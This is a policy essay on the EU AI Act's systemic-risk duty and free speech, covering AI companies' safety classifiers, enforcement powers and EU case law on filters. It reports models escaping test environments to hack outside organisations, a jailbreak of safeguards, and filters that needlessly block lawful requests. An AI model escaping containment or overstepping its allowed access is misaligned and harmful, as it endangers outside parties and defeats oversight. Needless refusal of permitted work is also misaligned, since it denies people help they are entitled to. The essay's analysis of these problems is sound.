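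*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable's filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, block penetration testing (attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses), writing code that exploits a flaw, and most biology research. When Fable blocks a request, an older model responds instead, either Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. A biology teacher whose question is blocked may therefore still get a useful answer, but not from the best model. This is less restrictive than refusing outright, though the older model can refuse too.

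Free-speech advocates might prefer vetting to filtering, because vetted users can ask more freely. But under vetting, the company decides whose purposes are legitimate, and anyone it rejects cannot use the model's full abilities, even for a lawful project. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos customers must also, by default, let the company retain their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

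Without Fable's filters, Anthropic would probably not have released an unfiltered Mythos to the public. It first kept Mythos's capabilities from nearly everyone, and says it developed the safeguards so that it could release those capabilities more broadly. Most people have the model only because it is filtered, although the filter blocks some requests unnecessarily.

### How narrow can the filter be?

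A filter that catches "most biology research" is broader than one that catches help with weapons. Recital (f) of the Code addresses this problem by encouraging "targeted methods" that reduce a risk while keeping beneficial abilities, for example by reducing biosecurity risks without unduly harming biomedical uses. It also acknowledges that these methods take more technical effort.

The recital is only encouragement, so a provider with a crude filter does not breach the Code by ignoring the recital. The incentive behind collateral censorship also gives providers a reason to block too much.

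Needless blocks annoy customers, though, and Anthropic has narrowed its filters several times. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% so that the filters would stop fewer harmless requests by mistake. The company still blocked work that has both harmless and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

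Pogorelec reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, a large share of the earlier blocks did not improve safety, so Article 55 cannot have required them.

In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged that its cybersecurity classifiers would keep blocking "some benign or borderline uses" while it worked to improve them. It wanted a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. The Code requires a safety margin but lets the provider decide how wide to make it, so a cautious company can block much lawful activity and still describe this as compliance.

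Constantin's report of the August change appeared on 7 August 2026, five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. If fear of EU fines were the main influence on these filters, one would expect Anthropic to tighten them that week. One company's decision is weak evidence, particularly since Anthropic must have prepared the change earlier, but it shows that a provider can reduce its filtering while the duty is in force.

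### Personalised political manipulation

The political consultant with 200,000 fake accounts poses a very different problem. Unlike instructions for growing a pathogen, which are dangerous in anyone's hands, a friendly message about bus fares isn't dangerous in itself, even if it ends by suggesting that voting is a waste of time.

An output filter that checks one answer at a time examines very little of the campaign. To stop the campaign by its content, the filter would have to block ordinary political persuasion, including the student's case for nuclear power. The consultant could still easily evade it by asking for chatty messages without mentioning politics and adding the political part by hand.

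The provider can do better by looking at accounts. It can detect hundreds of automated conversations that follow the same plan, limit how many messages a new customer can generate, and check the identity of customers who place large orders. It can also pass information to social media companies, which can see the fake accounts. These measures suit manipulation because a campaign needs time and volume, so a provider that notices one on the second day may still prevent most of the harm.

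Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company identified and disrupted malicious operations in seven areas, including influence operations, between December 2025 and August 2026. In each case the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Because it published the most notable cases, they show that monitoring can find campaigns but not what share of them it finds.

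Companies have disagreed about how to classify the risk of manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and said it would deal with influence operations through its usage rules and investigations. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. OpenAI and Google have both signed the Code, so they now have to assess manipulation whether or not their own frameworks cover it.

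Measuring the risk is hard too. Anthropic tests whether a model can run an influence campaign on its own. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary of the original test, describes a simulated social media platform where the model must deal with moderators and opponents. One scenario is a fake grassroots campaign to suppress voting. The company uses a version of the model with reduced safety training, so the test measures ability rather than willingness.

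The version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and because its targets were simulated people. These are fair objections, but Measure 4.1 requires the provider to allow for such uncertainty in its safety margin, so it can't treat an inconclusive result as evidence that the model is safe. The margin might justify closer monitoring of bulk users, but that wouldn't mean the chatbot should stop discussing elections.

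Claude still discusses politics and elections often. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. In the United States, about 5.75% of conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics or social issues, and about 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. This last figure is very rough, because it would represent only about five conversations if it applies to the whole sample.

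Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share of US conversations touching on politics rose to about 10% on Election Day. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. In judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote. These figures cover only the US and don't show how often the model declined or what European users experience. But a company that has signed the Code can evidently let its model discuss politics on a large scale while looking for abuse separately.

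A provider could plausibly mitigate the risk of manipulation without any refusals, if its monitoring is quick enough. A sensible provider would probably still train the model to refuse someone who openly asks for a scheme to trick people out of voting. Such refusals would block very little lawful speech, because the user has said that the aim is to deceive.

Monitoring has drawbacks too, because people may speak less freely about politics if they know a company is analysing their conversations, even when it blocks nothing. The Code's examples include privacy-preserving logging, which can reduce the intrusion, but monitoring used in place of filters may still intrude on users.

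| Measure | Biological weapons help | Personalised political manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Removes some specialist knowledge, but the model may recover it | Little use, because persuasion draws on general language skills |
| Refusal training | Useful, but users may get round it | Useful against openly deceptive requests |
| Output filter | Strong, because a single answer can be recognisably dangerous | Weak, because each message can look like ordinary opinion |
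| Staged access | Strong, but shuts out the public | Useful for bulk access, excessive for ordinary chat |
| Account monitoring | A useful backup, but often too late | Strong, because a campaign takes many messages |

Cyber offence is closer to the biological case. One working piece of attack code can do damage, so filters are useful, but defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. Anthropic therefore let all Fable 5.1 users look for flaws in source code but kept blocking riskier work. Loss of control is different because the danger comes from what the model does rather than what it tells people. A provider can limit the model's access to tools or monitor its actions without filtering political opinion.

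### Telling the AI Office what the model refuses

Whatever measures the provider chooses, it must explain them to the AI Office in a Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the provider must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state what might make that justification fail. It must also state whether outside actors, including governments, influenced its decision to go ahead. Under Measure 7.3, it must provide the test results and describe every safety mitigation and its limitations.

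Measure 7.1 requires the provider to describe how it intends the model to behave. The description must include the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts). It must also list the topics on which the provider wants the model to refuse requests.

For this last item, the provider reports the topics it has chosen. The AI Office does not supply them and the Code sets no minimum number, so the list is not an official blacklist. A provider could report that its model refuses no topics, provided the rest of its report showed that the risks were acceptable without refusals.

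The wording also covers refusals unrelated to systemic risks. For example, a company that trained its model to refuse questions about corruption in a particular government would have to list that topic. The list would leave out refusals the company did not intend, such as when the model misclassifies a cooking question as a request about poisons.

The disclosure could therefore help an official notice political suppression by a company. It is less useful to the public, since only the AI Office is entitled to the full report. Under Measure 10.2, the provider publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive details. The measure does not specifically require the summary to include the list of refusal topics.

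### What providers did before the duty applied

Many of these safeguards began as company policy. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for severe risks, in September 2023, before EU lawmakers had agreed on the AI Act. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers intended to block help with chemical and biological weapons. That July, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a two-stage monitor, which first picked out conversations about biology and then checked whether the answers were dangerous.

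The duty to mitigate began to apply on 2 August 2025, so it did not legally require these earlier measures. However, the Act was already law when the 2025 releases came out, and the companies may have been preparing for it. Anthropic was also monitoring for misuse before the duty applied, and published a report on malicious uses of Claude in March 2025.

Later changes have had other causes too. In the summer of 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models after someone jailbroke their safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". The EU AI Act was therefore not the cause of any stricter filter that European users met that July.

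Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risks. Anthropic uses it for both the EU's Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, so even this compliance document doesn't show how much of the company's approach is due to the EU.

Article 55 does make it harder to abandon a safeguard. Under a voluntary policy, a company could remove its biological weapons filter simply by changing its own rules. Now it would first have to show that the risk remained acceptable, perhaps because it had found a better method or restricted the model to vetted users. A company that removed a filter on ordinary political opinion would have much less to justify, since such a filter does little to prevent manipulation.

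## Could the Commission use the duty to press for the suppression of lawful speech?

The AI Act gives the European Commission no express power to order a company to stop its model from expressing an opinion or discussing a lawful subject. Critics argue that the Commission may not need one, because a company that could face a large fine under a loosely worded duty may suppress controversial material without an order, especially if the politician in charge of enforcement has hinted that it should.

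Calvet-Bademunt (2024) made this case in *Safeguarding Freedom of Expression in the AI Era*, shortly before the first draft of the Code appeared. He is a senior research fellow at The Future of Free Speech, a US think tank based at Vanderbilt University. He argues that the duty rewards companies for suppressing too much and puts a politician above the officials who enforce it. He cites the DSA, which imposes a similar duty on large online platforms, as evidence that a commissioner may abuse this kind of power.

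### The incentive to suppress too much

A provider can breach Article 55 by doing too little about a systemic risk, but the article sets no penalty for doing too much. If a model refuses to write an article criticising a government's border policy, the user has no claim under Article 55.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

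Suppose such a company's lawyers think that answering questions about a contested subject adds a 2% chance of a €100 million fine, an expected cost of €2 million. If blocking the subject would remove that risk and lose only €500,000 in business, a company that cared only about money would block it, even if every blocked answer would have been lawful.

The figures are invented, but they show that a company gains from blocking a subject only if doing so makes a fine less likely. Refusing to help with dangerous pathogens plausibly does. Refusing to express opinions about immigration is much less likely to, because it does little to stop an organised manipulation campaign, and the AI Office would have to explain what systemic risk those opinions create. A company that suppressed an opinion would therefore be acting mostly on its guess about what officials want.

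*That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025), a report on AI and free speech in six jurisdictions, connects the problem to a 2018 warning from the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression. The rapporteur advised governments not to make companies restrict content under vague or complex legal standards when the penalties are severe and no judge is involved beforehand. Article 55 fits most of this description, since the fines are large and courts become involved only afterwards. But it requires companies to mitigate risks, which they can often do without restricting content.

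The same report gives an example of how companies react to legal threats. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT made false statements about him. ChatGPT later began ending conversations abruptly when his name came up. Experts suggested that OpenAI had simply programmed it to refuse certain names, which would have blocked true statements about Hood along with the false ones.

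But OpenAI knew from Hood's threat which name was causing the trouble and could easily block it, whereas Article 55 doesn't specify a subject for companies to avoid. Companies would have a much stronger incentive to suppress a subject if an official named it.

Companies also have commercial reasons not to block too much, as Anthropic's loosening of its biology filters in August 2026 suggests. Those reasons are weaker for unpopular opinions, because a company may lose few customers by refusing to write them.

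Despite their criticism, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues rank the EU second of six jurisdictions for protecting free speech in generative AI. It scored 91.3%, compared with 93.8% for the United States and 12% for China. They describe the "poorly defined" rules on systemic risk as a cause for concern in an otherwise strong legal framework, which is a weaker claim than saying the EU has imposed censorship.

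### A politician in charge of enforcement

The AI Office is part of the Commission, and the commissioner responsible for it is Henna Virkkunen, a former Finnish minister and member of the European Parliament. Calvet-Bademunt accepts that competent technical staff may do the daily work, but he worries that they are supervised by a commissioner who is, or has been, active in politics. He adds that "public security" and "safety", which both appear in the Act's definition of systemic risk, are among the reasons governments most often give for shutting down the internet.

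Governments have already influenced what chatbots say about politicians. FIRE's *People want AI regulation* describes a 2024 case in which Google's Gemini replied that some experts had called the policies of the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, fascist. The Indian government accused Google of breaking the law, and for much of that year Google restricted Gemini's ability to give factual answers about Modi. This is close to what the critics fear in Europe, although it happened under Indian law.

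Jacob Mchangama writes in an article published by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, that the AI Act requires "platforms" to mitigate systemic risks, which could lead them to remove lawful deepfakes that criticise politicians. But Article 55 applies to model providers, and platforms have their own systemic-risk duty in the DSA. Mchangama runs The Future of Free Speech, so the article repeats that organisation's argument and is not independent support for it.

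The article also reports a FIRE poll from May 2025, in which 69% of respondents were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. That shows the concern is widespread, but the question wasn't about the EU or its AI Act.

The argument that the Act has a political enforcer has some force because the EU could have set up an independent regulator. The EU treaties require independent authorities to supervise data protection, for example, but the Act does not require the AI Office to be independent. The independent experts on the Scientific Panel can raise an alert about a model but cannot block a political decision.

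The panel's influence over requests for information is limited too. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that at least a third of the members must agree before the panel can ask the Commission to request information. The panel must show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and the AI Office may still refuse.

Calvet-Bademunt also complained in 2024 that the Act's definition of systemic risk, unlike the DSA's, does not mention freedom of expression. The omission matters less than it may seem, because the definition refers to fundamental rights, which include freedom of expression, and the final Code mentions that freedom by name.

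### Thierry Breton's letters

Thierry Breton was the commissioner responsible for the DSA until September 2024. Calvet-Bademunt uses four episodes from his time in office to show how an official can use a duty to mitigate systemic risk.

During riots in France in the summer of 2023, Breton warned that the EU could use the DSA to shut down platforms that failed to act against problematic posts. He softened the statement after 66 civil society organisations objected.

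In October, after the war between Israel and Hamas began, he wrote to Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube. Calvet-Bademunt says the letters wrongly equated illegal content with disinformation. This criticism is serious because false statements about a war are often lawful, and a platform that received such a letter could easily conclude that the Commission wanted them removed.

The third episode is an allegation, reported in February 2024, that Breton had pressed the technical team working on the DSA to pursue investigations against X. If true, it would support the concern about politicians supervising technical staff, but it is weaker evidence than the letters Breton openly sent.

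In August 2024, Elon Musk was about to interview Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, live on X. Breton wrote to Musk that the Commission was monitoring risks in the EU from "content that may incite violence, hate, and racism", and mentioned debates and interviews during elections. Incitement to violence is generally illegal in Europe, but nobody yet knew what Trump would say, and the interview itself was plainly lawful political speech.

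The interview went ahead. The Commission said that Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president, Ursula von der Leyen, or the other commissioners. Civil society groups objected to what they saw as interference in another country's politics. Breton resigned the following month in a dispute with von der Leyen over his reappointment, and in December 2025 the US State Department barred him from getting a visa.

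The Commission's formal action against X was narrower than Breton's letters. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and fined X €120 million in December 2025 for the misleading design of its paid verification badge, shortcomings in its public record of advertisements, and its failure to give researchers proper access to data. None of these findings required X to remove an opinion. The Commission said at the time that it was still investigating how X dealt with illegal content and information manipulation.

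These episodes show that a commissioner can use a systemic-risk duty to put pressure on lawful speech. They are poor evidence that the pressure works, because the interview went ahead as planned and Musk publicly mocked Breton. A company more eager to stay on good terms with the Commission might have behaved differently.

Publicity also helped limit the damage. Breton published his letter to Musk, so journalists and campaigners could object within hours. A private remark to an AI company would be much harder to challenge, especially if the company responded by changing a filter. Users might notice that a chatbot had become more evasive about migration but would have no way of knowing why.

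### The House Judiciary Committee's reports

Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee have made much wider accusations in two reports titled *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, published in July 2025 and February 2026. The reports, which draw partly on documents the committee subpoenaed from technology companies, argue that the DSA and earlier EU initiatives pushed platforms to restrict lawful political speech. They argue that this also harmed Americans, because platforms often apply one set of rules worldwide.

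One of the committee's examples comes from a workshop the Commission held on the DSA in May 2025. According to the committee, an exercise there treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. In the exercise, the phrase accompanied a picture of a woman in a hijab with a caption calling her a terrorist in disguise. That context makes the classification less absurd, but it doesn't settle whether the phrase itself would be illegal. The phrase is an ordinary political slogan, and a platform that removed it everywhere would suppress a lot of lawful speech.

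The Commission replies that nothing in the DSA requires a platform to remove lawful content, and that other EU and national laws define what is illegal. It also says that platforms make the great majority of their moderation decisions under their own terms of service. The Commission is right about the law, but its point about terms of service doesn't rule out pressure, because a platform may have tightened its terms to satisfy the Commission, which is the committee's complaint.

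The February 2026 report also argues that supposedly voluntary codes, such as the EU's code on disinformation, were not voluntary in practice. This criticism could apply to the AI Code, since signatories can expect easier treatment. But the reports mainly attack the DSA, and their evidence concerns companies that decide which of their users' posts to keep. It does not show that officials have used Article 55 to influence a model's answers. The reports are also the work of one party's staff and quote only selected documents.

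### What the Commission can do under the AI Act

Articles 91 to 93 set out the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models, and Article 101 deals with fines.

| Article | Power | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and the information must be needed to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it if necessary | The documents must be insufficient to assess compliance, or the purpose must be to investigate a systemic risk |
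| 93 | Request measures, including risk mitigation, or ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step must be "necessary and appropriate", and a request for risk mitigation must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and must have had a chance to respond |

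A provider can be fined without breaching Article 55. Refusing a request for information is enough, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a more gradual process, in which the Commission first sends another request and a company that fails to answer then risks a fine.

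Before using its powers under any of these articles, the European Commission can turn to its mildest tool, "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. In its published answers, it calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and says the AI Office may use its formal powers when they are not sufficient. The AI Office had been holding such talks for a year before it could fine anyone.

Suppose a commissioner wants a provider to stop its model from writing essays against immigration. The AI Office could ask for documents on how the provider assesses manipulation and which topics the model refuses. It could then test the model, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states.

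The Commission can request mitigation under Article 93 only if its evaluation has given rise to a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. A collection of offensive essays would not be enough. Essays that any small model could write would hardly meet the Act's definition of such a risk.

The formal route is therefore an awkward way to suppress an opinion, and a commissioner could achieve more with less effort by raising the subject in a dialogue with the provider. The commissioner might say that other companies' models were more careful about immigration, or that the Commission was watching closely before an election. These remarks would not be a legal request, but a company negotiating over several other problems might decide that the essays weren't worth an argument.

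Article 93 also lets a provider offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. This is a sensible way to settle a dispute about, say, security testing, but it could also turn a concession made under pressure into a legal obligation. If a provider offered to block a political subject and the Commission made that commitment binding, the provider would need the agreement of the Commission or a court to stop blocking it. The commitment would still have to address a systemic risk, but a provider eager to settle would have little reason to object if it didn't.

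### Checks on these powers

The Commission must act proportionately, so it should not demand more than it needs to deal with the risk. If closer monitoring of bulk accounts would stop a manipulation campaign, the Commission should not ask the provider to block political discussion for everyone. The Commission is also bound by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which matters particularly when a demand would limit expression.

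Article 94 gives providers procedural rights borrowed from the EU's rules on product safety. Broadly, the Commission must give reasons for a measure, tell the provider how to challenge it, and let the provider respond before it acts, unless the matter is too urgent. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings.

A provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice. The judges can annul a decision that goes beyond the Commission's powers, and they can reduce or increase a fine themselves.

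These protections against a formal order to suppress lawful speech can come too late. A case can take years, and bringing one doesn't automatically suspend the decision. If the Commission ordered a change two months before an election, the provider would have to persuade the court to suspend the order quickly, because the election would be over before the court decided the case.

The courts also offer little protection against informal pressure, because they generally review acts with legal effects, and a remark in a meeting has none. Usually only the provider is in a position to complain, and it won't if it has decided to cooperate. Users who lose access to lawful answers may never find out, and would struggle to challenge in court a decision addressed to someone else.

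Under the DSA, a platform that removes a post must generally tell the person who posted it why, and that person can contest the removal. Article 55 of the AI Act gives no similar right to someone whose chatbot refuses a lawful request.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He writes that the document, titled "Simple request for information", was not easy to answer, and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

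Virkkunen told Euractiv that week that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they secured their models and infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored the use of models after release. She did not name the companies. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they complied with EU copyright rules.

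The question about monitoring use is the one of these that bears most directly on free speech. A company could satisfy the Commission by looking for large-scale abuse, but it could also read more of its users' conversations than it needs to. But asking how a company detects abuse is very different from asking it to make its model refuse to discuss a subject.

Two incidents that summer gave the Commission more urgent concerns. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

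At a Commission briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked about OpenAI's incidents. The spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The threat was public and fairly blunt, but it concerned models that were out of control, not the content of their answers to users.

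The Commission then responded to the incidents more formally. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and whether developers can still monitor advanced models. The following week, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies.

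*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises that report. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen, without naming the companies, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. The security questions included whether the models ran in environments they could not break out of.

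By late November the Commission had sent further questions. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December, or the start could slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

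Any such case would first have to address the Act's exemption for research. Both incidents happened during testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers doubt whether the Act applies to testing. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission wins this argument, Article 55 will cover more of the companies' internal work, but the companies will have no new reason to make their models refuse political questions.

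### Complaints that enforcement is too weak

Free-speech advocates worry about what the Commission might do with its powers, but other critics say it is too slow to use them. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post". *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

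An open letter to EU leaders goes further, calling for the Commission to follow its information requests with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also calls for the EU to verify what companies report, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that the signatories include the think tank The Future Society, the organisation Pour Demain and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

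The AI Office is small for that task. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a slightly broader count of 40 people working on AI safety, out of 140 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain found the planned staffing and budget looked inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

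A team of that size could not check millions of answers for unwelcome opinions, and it has urgent work to do on models that break out of their test environments. Systematic censorship by the AI Office is therefore unlikely. These limits offer less protection against a politician who sends a threatening letter, because that requires very few staff.

A larger technical team at the Commission might reduce the pressure to filter too much. Officials who can test a model properly can see that a filter on political discussion does nothing to stop a manipulation campaign. If they cannot test it, they may have to rely on what the company shows them, and a long list of refused topics looks like evidence of caution. Free-speech advocates and supporters of stronger enforcement could therefore agree on hiring more evaluators, even if they disagree about how often the Commission should issue fines.

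The AI Office can also learn about problems from people outside it. The European Commission has opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a channel for businesses that build on a model to report its provider. It keeps these reports confidential. The whistleblower tool could be useful if a company secretly trained its model to hide information, or if an employee thought the company was ignoring a serious risk.

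A third tool lets any person or organisation complain about providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. It covers infringements of the Act, and refusing a lawful request is not in itself an infringement. Users may therefore find it easier to describe a breach when they object to a harmful answer than when they object to a refusal. If many people use the tool, the AI Office could receive more complaints about harmful answers than about refusals.

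### Whether any request has concerned lawful speech

As of early December 2026, there are no reports of the Commission using the AI Act to ask or order a provider to suppress lawful content. The known requests concern security, outside evaluation, monitoring, copyright and the summer's incidents. The Commission has not announced a fine or ordered a provider to restrict a model under Article 93. The companies and the Commission have also talked privately, so the public record cannot rule out informal pressure, but critics have not produced an example of it under this law.

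The Commission can still ask about speech-related risks. Its statement on the start of enforcement lists harmful manipulation and "threats to fundamental rights" among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The Commission could properly ask about either, for example by asking how a company detects networks of fake accounts. It would create a free-speech problem if it objected to the opinions those accounts expressed, or pressed the company to stop everyone else from discussing the same subject.

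We can infer fairly little from the first four months about how the Commission would behave in a heated political dispute, because the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic took up so much of its attention. France's presidential election in April 2027 will be a harder test. By then the Commission may be formally investigating several of the largest AI companies, and Breton also sent his most controversial letter during an election campaign.

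## Would EU free-speech law permit a compulsory filter?

EU law allows the legislature to make companies filter content, but only under strict conditions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has rejected compulsory filters in two cases and accepted them in a third. All three cases concerned copyright, and no court has applied these rulings to an AI model. The rulings suggest that a court might uphold a rule making public chatbots withhold instructions for biological weapons, but would probably strike down one making them block false content.

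### The right and its limits

Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to hold opinions, and to share and receive information and ideas, without interference by public authorities. The Charter has the same legal force as the EU treaties, so the CJEU can annul an EU law that violates it. It binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but it generally does not bind private companies.

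Article 11 has the same meaning and scope as Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention belongs to the Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, with its own court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the right to freedom of expression extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

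The right is not absolute. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a limitation on it must:

- be "provided for by law"
- respect the essence of the right
- genuinely serve an objective of general interest that the EU recognises, or protect other people's rights
- be necessary and proportionate.

The CJEU explained these conditions in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). A measure is proportionate if it can achieve its aim, no equally suitable measure is less onerous, and its harm is not out of proportion to the aim. The law must also set clear and precise rules, with minimum safeguards against abuse. These safeguards matter more when the decision is automated. A filter that blocks material before anyone sees it is a form of prior restraint, which requires a "particularly tight legal framework".

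### Scarlet Extended and Netlog

Scarlet was a Belgian internet service provider. SABAM, a society that licenses music for authors and composers, found that Scarlet's customers were sharing songs from its catalogue without paying. SABAM sued in 2004, and in 2007 a Brussels court ordered Scarlet to make it impossible for customers to send or receive files containing music from the catalogue. The court's expert had concluded only that filtering might be feasible, despite many technical obstacles. Scarlet appealed, and the appeal court asked the CJEU whether EU law allowed the order.

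The CJEU rejected a compulsory filter in *Scarlet Extended v SABAM* (C-70/10, 2011). The filter would have checked all communications by all of Scarlet's customers, preventively and indefinitely, at the company's expense. That was general monitoring, which the EU's e-commerce directive prohibited.

The Court also found that the order did not strike a fair balance between copyright and other fundamental rights. Scarlet would have had to run a complicated and costly system permanently, which would have seriously infringed its freedom to conduct a business. Identifying the users who sent illegal files would also have affected their right to the protection of personal data.

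The free-speech problem was that the filter "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content", and so could block lawful communications. Software might recognise a song, but whether sharing it is lawful depends on copyright exceptions that vary between countries. The work may also be out of copyright in some countries, or its author may have put it online for free.

SABAM made a similar demand of Netlog, a social network whose tens of millions of daily users could post music and video on their profiles. SABAM asked a Brussels court to order Netlog to stop making SABAM's music available, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day of delay. Netlog replied that it could comply only by filtering most of what its users stored. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012, case C-360/10), the CJEU ruled out such a filter for the same reasons, even though Netlog stored its users' files while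 Scarlet only transmitted them.

Neither judgment prohibits every filter. The Court considered systems that applied to everyone, indefinitely and at the company's expense, so it might have allowed a narrower or temporary one.

### Poland's challenge to upload filters

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large content-sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they make their "best efforts" to obtain a licence and to keep out works that rightholders have identified. To avoid liability, they must also act quickly when a rightholder reports an infringement, and try to stop the work from being uploaded again.

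The conditions do not mention filters. Poland asked the CJEU to annul them in case C-401/19 because it thought platforms could comply only by scanning uploads automatically. The EU institutions denied that the rules limited expression, and argued that the legislature was not responsible for any limitation.

The CJEU agreed with Poland on this point. Platforms had to review uploads in advance, and depending on the number and type of files, they would need automatic tools to do it. At the hearing, neither the institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative. The limitation was therefore a direct consequence of the liability rules, which made it "attributable to the EU legislature".

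Poland still lost because the Court considered the limitation justified. "Best efforts" is vague, but a law may use open wording to keep up with changing circumstances. Letting companies choose their own methods may even be necessary to respect their freedom to conduct a business. Poland's alternative, which would mainly have required platforms to seek licences and remove works after a complaint, was less restrictive but would have protected copyright less effectively.

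The Court relied heavily on the safeguards in Article 17:

- Platforms must not block lawful uploads. This is a result they have to achieve, so best efforts are not enough.
- Users can rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, parody and similar uses.
- A platform has to block a work only after the rightholder has supplied the relevant information.
- A platform does not have to block content if it would need to make its own independent assessment to know that the content is unlawful.
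- Users can complain about a block, have a person review it, and take the dispute to an out-of-court body or a judge.
- The Commission must consult users' organisations, among others, and issue guidance.

EFF, an American digital rights group, complained that the ruling recognised the tension between upload filters and free expression but did not ban them. Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Article 17 survives, but freedom of expression safeguards are key*, published the same day, emphasised the safeguards. These matter a great deal for the AI Act because Article 55 contains almost nothing like them.

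### Whose expression is a chatbot's answer?

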